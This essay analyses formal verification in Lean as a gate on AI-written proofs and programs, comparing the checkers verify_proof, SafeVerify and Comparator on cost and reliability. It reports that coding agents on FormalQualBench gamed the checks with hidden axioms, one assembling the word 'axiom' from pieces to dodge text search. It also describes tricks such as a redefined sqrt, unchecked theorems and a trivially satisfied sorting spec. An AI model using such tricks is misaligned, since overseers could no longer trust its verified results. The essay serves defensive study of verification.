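Critics mostly accept that a computer can check a proof, but they object that the proof is only as good as the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model the physical world well enough for proofs to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI risks. Software is easier to model because a programming language has exact rules, but someone still has to write down what the software should do.

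Even one line of well-known mathematics can be hard to specify. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how the mathematician David Loeffler first stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Loeffler's construction assigns one there. Two others, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that the statement should exclude s = 1. The assigned value was about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis.

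Readers of the 17-million-line proof have only about 20 lines of statements to examine, and experts have already vetted the most important statement. The specification of a new program can be much longer, and often nobody has examined it before.

### What does a strict check add to compiling?

A file can compile without errors and still not prove the theorem that the gate asked for. This one compiles:

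```lean
namespace Trick
def sqrt (x : Nat) : Nat := x
theorem root_of_four : sqrt 4 = 4 := rfl
end Trick
```

The file defines its own `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged, so Lean correctly accepts the proof of a theorem that seems to state that the square root of 4 is 4. Xin and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a custom command with a harmless name adds a false axiom, from which any theorem can be proved.

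On FormalQualBench, a benchmark from Math Inc, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that compiled but relied on workarounds of this kind. One submission assembled the word "axiom" from two pieces during compilation, so a text search of the file would not have found it.

The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious. Many published proofs have not had this check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that by mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests needed to interpret that code.

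Three tools offer strict checks of a proof against a separate statement. They differ mainly in how much they trust the submission.

AXLE's `verify_proof` is the fastest check. It elaborates the submission with Mathlib already loaded, compares the theorem with the assigned statement, and rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or use any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. However, it doesn't verify that the kernel checked every theorem in the file. A submission can use a low-level command to add a theorem with kernel checking turned off, and Xin and colleagues show that `verify_proof` then accepts a "proof" of `False`. They have not seen this in real traffic.

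SafeVerify catches that trick by compiling the statement and the submission separately, comparing the compiled files and replaying the proof in the kernel. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify does not check for `implemented_by`, an instruction that makes Lean run a different function from the one in the source. This doesn't affect a theorem that the kernel checks, but it is a serious gap in a gate on software, because the code that runs may not be the code that the proof is about. Banning the instruction in submitted files closes the gap.

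Comparator, which EUREKA uses for its final check, requires the least trust. Besides comparing the statements and replaying the proof, it confirms that the two files agree on every definition the statement uses and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*. It reads text exports made inside a sandbox instead of loading Lean's compiled files, because a malformed file could attack the checker. It still relies on the sandbox, the kernel, the statement file, and everything that file imports. It also assumes that the operator has not already compiled the submission elsewhere on the machine, since the submission's code could have altered the statement file.

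Comparator also can't check whether a submitted definition is sensible. Suppose that to pass a gate, a prover must fill in an answer to a conjecture and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The operator wants "true" or "false", but the prover could enter the conjecture itself. The proof is then trivial, and Comparator accepts it. Its developers therefore advise always having a person or another program review submitted definitions.

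### How long do the three tools take?

Xin and colleagues ran all three on the same 1,000 requests, a random sample of AXLE's real traffic. They used a rented machine with 16 processors, ran four requests at a time and allowed ten minutes for each:

| Tool | Median time | Average time | No verdict | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 9.2 s | 0 | 58 or 59 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37 s | 1 | 51 |
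| Comparator | 95.7 s | 151 s | 62 | 58 |

The averages here come from dividing the published total times by 1,000. The acceptance counts come from the published comparisons between pairs of tools.

Comparator's median time is 99 times that of `verify_proof`, but its average is only 16 times as long, because slow proofs account for most of `verify_proof`'s average. Both SafeVerify and Comparator reload the imported libraries for every request and replay the submission's declarations in the kernel.

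Comparator and `verify_proof` agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished. This is good evidence that `verify_proof`, the faster tool, works on ordinary submissions, but little evidence that it catches proofs designed to deceive, because the sample apparently contained none.

The other 62 requests reached Comparator's ten-minute limit and used about a quarter of its total time. Nearly all of that time was avoidable, because `verify_proof` rejected at least 61 of the 62. It accepted 58 of the requests that Comparator finished and 58 of the 999 that SafeVerify finished, so it can have accepted at most one of the requests that timed out in Comparator.

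SafeVerify and `verify_proof` gave different verdicts on seven requests, all of them valid proofs that SafeVerify rejected. Each proof used private helper definitions, and Lean includes the file name in a private definition's internal name. The same helper therefore had different internal names in the statement file and the submission, so SafeVerify reported it as missing. The seven proofs were 12% of the 58 valid proofs on which SafeVerify gave a verdict.

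### What does each accepted proof cost to check?

A gate has to check bad submissions as well as good ones, so the cost per accepted proof is the cost of one check divided by the share of submissions that pass. Comparator accepted 58 of the 938 requests it finished, or one in 16. A gate would also reject requests that time out, which lowers the share to one in 17.

At five cents per processor-hour, the rate used in earlier sections, the 16-processor machine costs 80 cents an hour. Comparator needed it for about 38 seconds per request, or 10.5 hours in all:

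| Method | Cost per submission | Cost per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.05 cents | 0.9 cents |
| SafeVerify | 0.21 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Comparator | 0.84 cents | 14.5 cents |
| `verify_proof`, then Comparator on what passes | 0.10 cents | 1.7 cents |

EUREKA finds a PutnamBench proof for 17 cents. If a gate used only Comparator and received submissions like these, checking a proof would cost 85% as much as finding it.

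The combined method is more than eight times cheaper because Comparator runs on only 58 or 59 of the 1,000 submissions. The 1.7-cent estimate is based on the assumption that Comparator takes as long on these as on the average request. If it took the full ten minutes on each, the cost would be 4.2 cents.

Adding the filter can't let in a false proof that Comparator would have stopped, because a submission has to pass both checks. The filter could reject a valid proof, but in this sample it rejected nothing that Comparator accepted. The filter runs the submitter's code during elaboration, so it also needs a sandbox. AXLE's sandbox blocks network access and stops a submission from writing files.

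These costs would all be 50% higher if the machine cost $1.20 an hour. They could also be lower, because running four checks at a time may have left many of the 16 processors idle. If each check used only one processor and the operator could keep the others busy, Comparator alone would cost 3.6 cents per accepted proof.

The share of submissions that pass matters just as much. AXLE's users can send it drafts mid-search, and those often fail. At a gate, a much higher share may pass, as with the 71% of VeriContest proofs that passed the first official check. At that rate, Comparator would cost 1.2 cents per accepted proof even without a filter. The 15 cents and the 17 cents come from different sets of proofs, so comparing them shows how expensive checking can become but doesn't give the cost of checking EUREKA's own proofs.

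Anyone can waste the operator's money by writing submissions that pass the filter and then make Comparator run until the time limit. Each would cost the operator about 3.3 cents, so 100,000 would cost $3,300. The operator could charge a small fee per submission, which would hardly affect a prover whose proofs usually pass.

In Necula's scheme, every recipient checks the proof independently. If 20 recipients used Comparator, together they would spend about as much on checking the proof as EUREKA spent on finding it. They don't need the cheap filter, because the proof they receive has already passed someone else's check.

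### What if the checker is wrong?

Checking proofs cheaply is no help if a prover can fool the checker. In 2026 people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems:

| Published | Weakness | Role of AI | Could it fool Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A kernel bug that code in the same process could exploit | Found with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| 28 July | A kernel bug in the handling of some data types | Helped to produce a false "disproof" | Yes |
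| 9 September | A faulty text-handling function outside the kernel | Found with GPT-5.6 | Not reported |

The July bug that affected Comparator was the most serious for a gate. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

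The bug concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the kernel's handling of some of these types bypassed its type checker. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit the official kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda at the same time. An attacker may therefore be able to fool two checkers by using a separate flaw in each, without finding one that they share.

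The bug published on 22 July mattered less because, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes, code running in the same process as the kernel already had simpler ways to make the kernel accept a bad proof. Comparator replays the exported proof outside the sandbox where that code runs.

In the September case, Lean's editor showed its usual success marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a flaw in a low-level function for cutting up text and stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault. The flaw was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

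So far, AI models seem to exploit kernel bugs only when people ask them to. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent attempt it unasked. The agents in FormalQualBench added axioms instead, which is easier because it requires no bug. But a gate that blocks the easy tricks gives a prover more reason to look for hard ones, and current models are good at finding them.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Lean now comes with four besides the official kernel, and Comparator's "paranoid" mode uses several of them. In the Lean Kernel Arena's figures for the whole of Mathlib, lean4lean, con-leche and nanoda together take 2.2 times as long as the official kernel, so running these three as well as the official kernel would make the replay step take about three times as long. The rest of the check, including compilation, would take the same time as before.

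They also produced con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner's first attempt, in the summer of 2026, was a program that justified each step of each check in a simple form of set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche avoids this bookkeeping because a single proof covers the whole program, so each check runs at full speed.

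According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each Lean type corresponds to a set, and each proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

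Con-leche is still faster than the official kernel, and de Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

Some assumptions remain. The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a kernel bug could have let a faulty proof through. The proof would have had to trigger that bug by accident, which is much less likely than an attacker exploiting one deliberately. Lean's compiler or its arithmetic library could also contain an error that makes the running program differ from the verified one. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler, and the same error is unlikely to occur in both.

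The correctness proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean needs the usual axioms plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", sets too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino and Bresolin, 2026) proves that Lean and this extended set theory establish exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. Most claims about what a program computes are of this kind. For a gate, this assumption is a much smaller risk than a programming error or a bad specification.

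### How close are AI provers to gating programs?

The closest evidence comes from Ganguly and colleagues' tests of EUREKA on three benchmarks. VERINA requires only proofs, while AlgoVeri also requires the programs. NTP4VC consists of verification conditions, which are logical statements that a verification tool derives from a program and that together imply the program is correct.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Proved | Specification refuted | Token cost per task |
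|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 188 | 1 | 5.6 cents |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 77 | 0 | 9.1 cents |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 585 | 9 | 9.8 cents |

If EUREKA's final checks with Comparator cost the same 0.84 cents as in the AXLE test, one check adds 15% to the cost of a VERINA task and about 9% to the others, which is low enough that the check could serve as a gate.

These results are far better than those of slightly older systems. In the comparisons Ganguly and colleagues cite, the best general-purpose model proved 19.6% of VERINA with up to 128 attempts per task, and no model proved more than 3% of NTP4VC. Most of the improvement comes from agents that revise their work using Lean's feedback.

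The tasks are small, however. The median accepted file adds 81 lines on NTP4VC and 206 on AlgoVeri, where the lines include the program. A larger program also has many conditions to prove, and a gate rejects it if even one is unproved. EUREKA proved 99% of the NTP4VC conditions, excluding the nine that were refuted. If a program had 50 conditions, each with an independent 99% chance of being proved, the whole program would pass about 60% of the time.

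The refutations support the critics' point about specifications. The faulty VERINA task left out a condition that its theorem needed, so no proof was possible. Across VERINA and NTP4VC, EUREKA showed that ten of 789 supplied statements (1.3%) were false. Experts had prepared these benchmarks for publication, so specifications that a company writes for its own code may contain more errors.

An earlier result suggests a higher rate of faulty statements. In 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved 84.7% of VERINA and refuted about 23 more tasks, which brought its total to 96.8%. EUREKA has since proved all but one of the current statements. A statement can't be both provable and refutable, so someone must have corrected nearly all of the faulty ones in between.

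Finding such errors is cheap; EUREKA's ten refutation runs cost 26 cents in total. Before using a specification, a gate's operator could have a prover try to refute it.

But this only finds specifications that ask for something impossible. A specification that asks for too little is more dangerous, because a bad program can satisfy it:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
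    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem that the output of `mySort` is in increasing order is true because the program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof is valid and uses no forbidden axioms, so it would pass `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and Comparator with every available kernel. A proper specification would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

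This problem arises for a gate on AI-written code whenever the AI writes both the program and the proof, as in AlgoVeri. The program is then one of the submitted definitions that, according to Comparator's developers, need a further reviewer. A prover can help here too. If it can prove that an obviously useless program meets the specification, the specification is too weak. But someone has to think of the useless program, or at least recognise that it is useless.

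Reviewing a specification takes human time, which costs far more than the computing. At an assumed $100 an hour, one hour of an expert's work costs the same as 12,000 Comparator checks, or nearly 600 of EUREKA's PutnamBench proofs. The expense is easiest to justify when a gate can reuse the specification many times. For example, a company that asks AI agents to keep making the same sorting routine faster can review one specification and apply it to every new version. Each program that does something new needs its own review.
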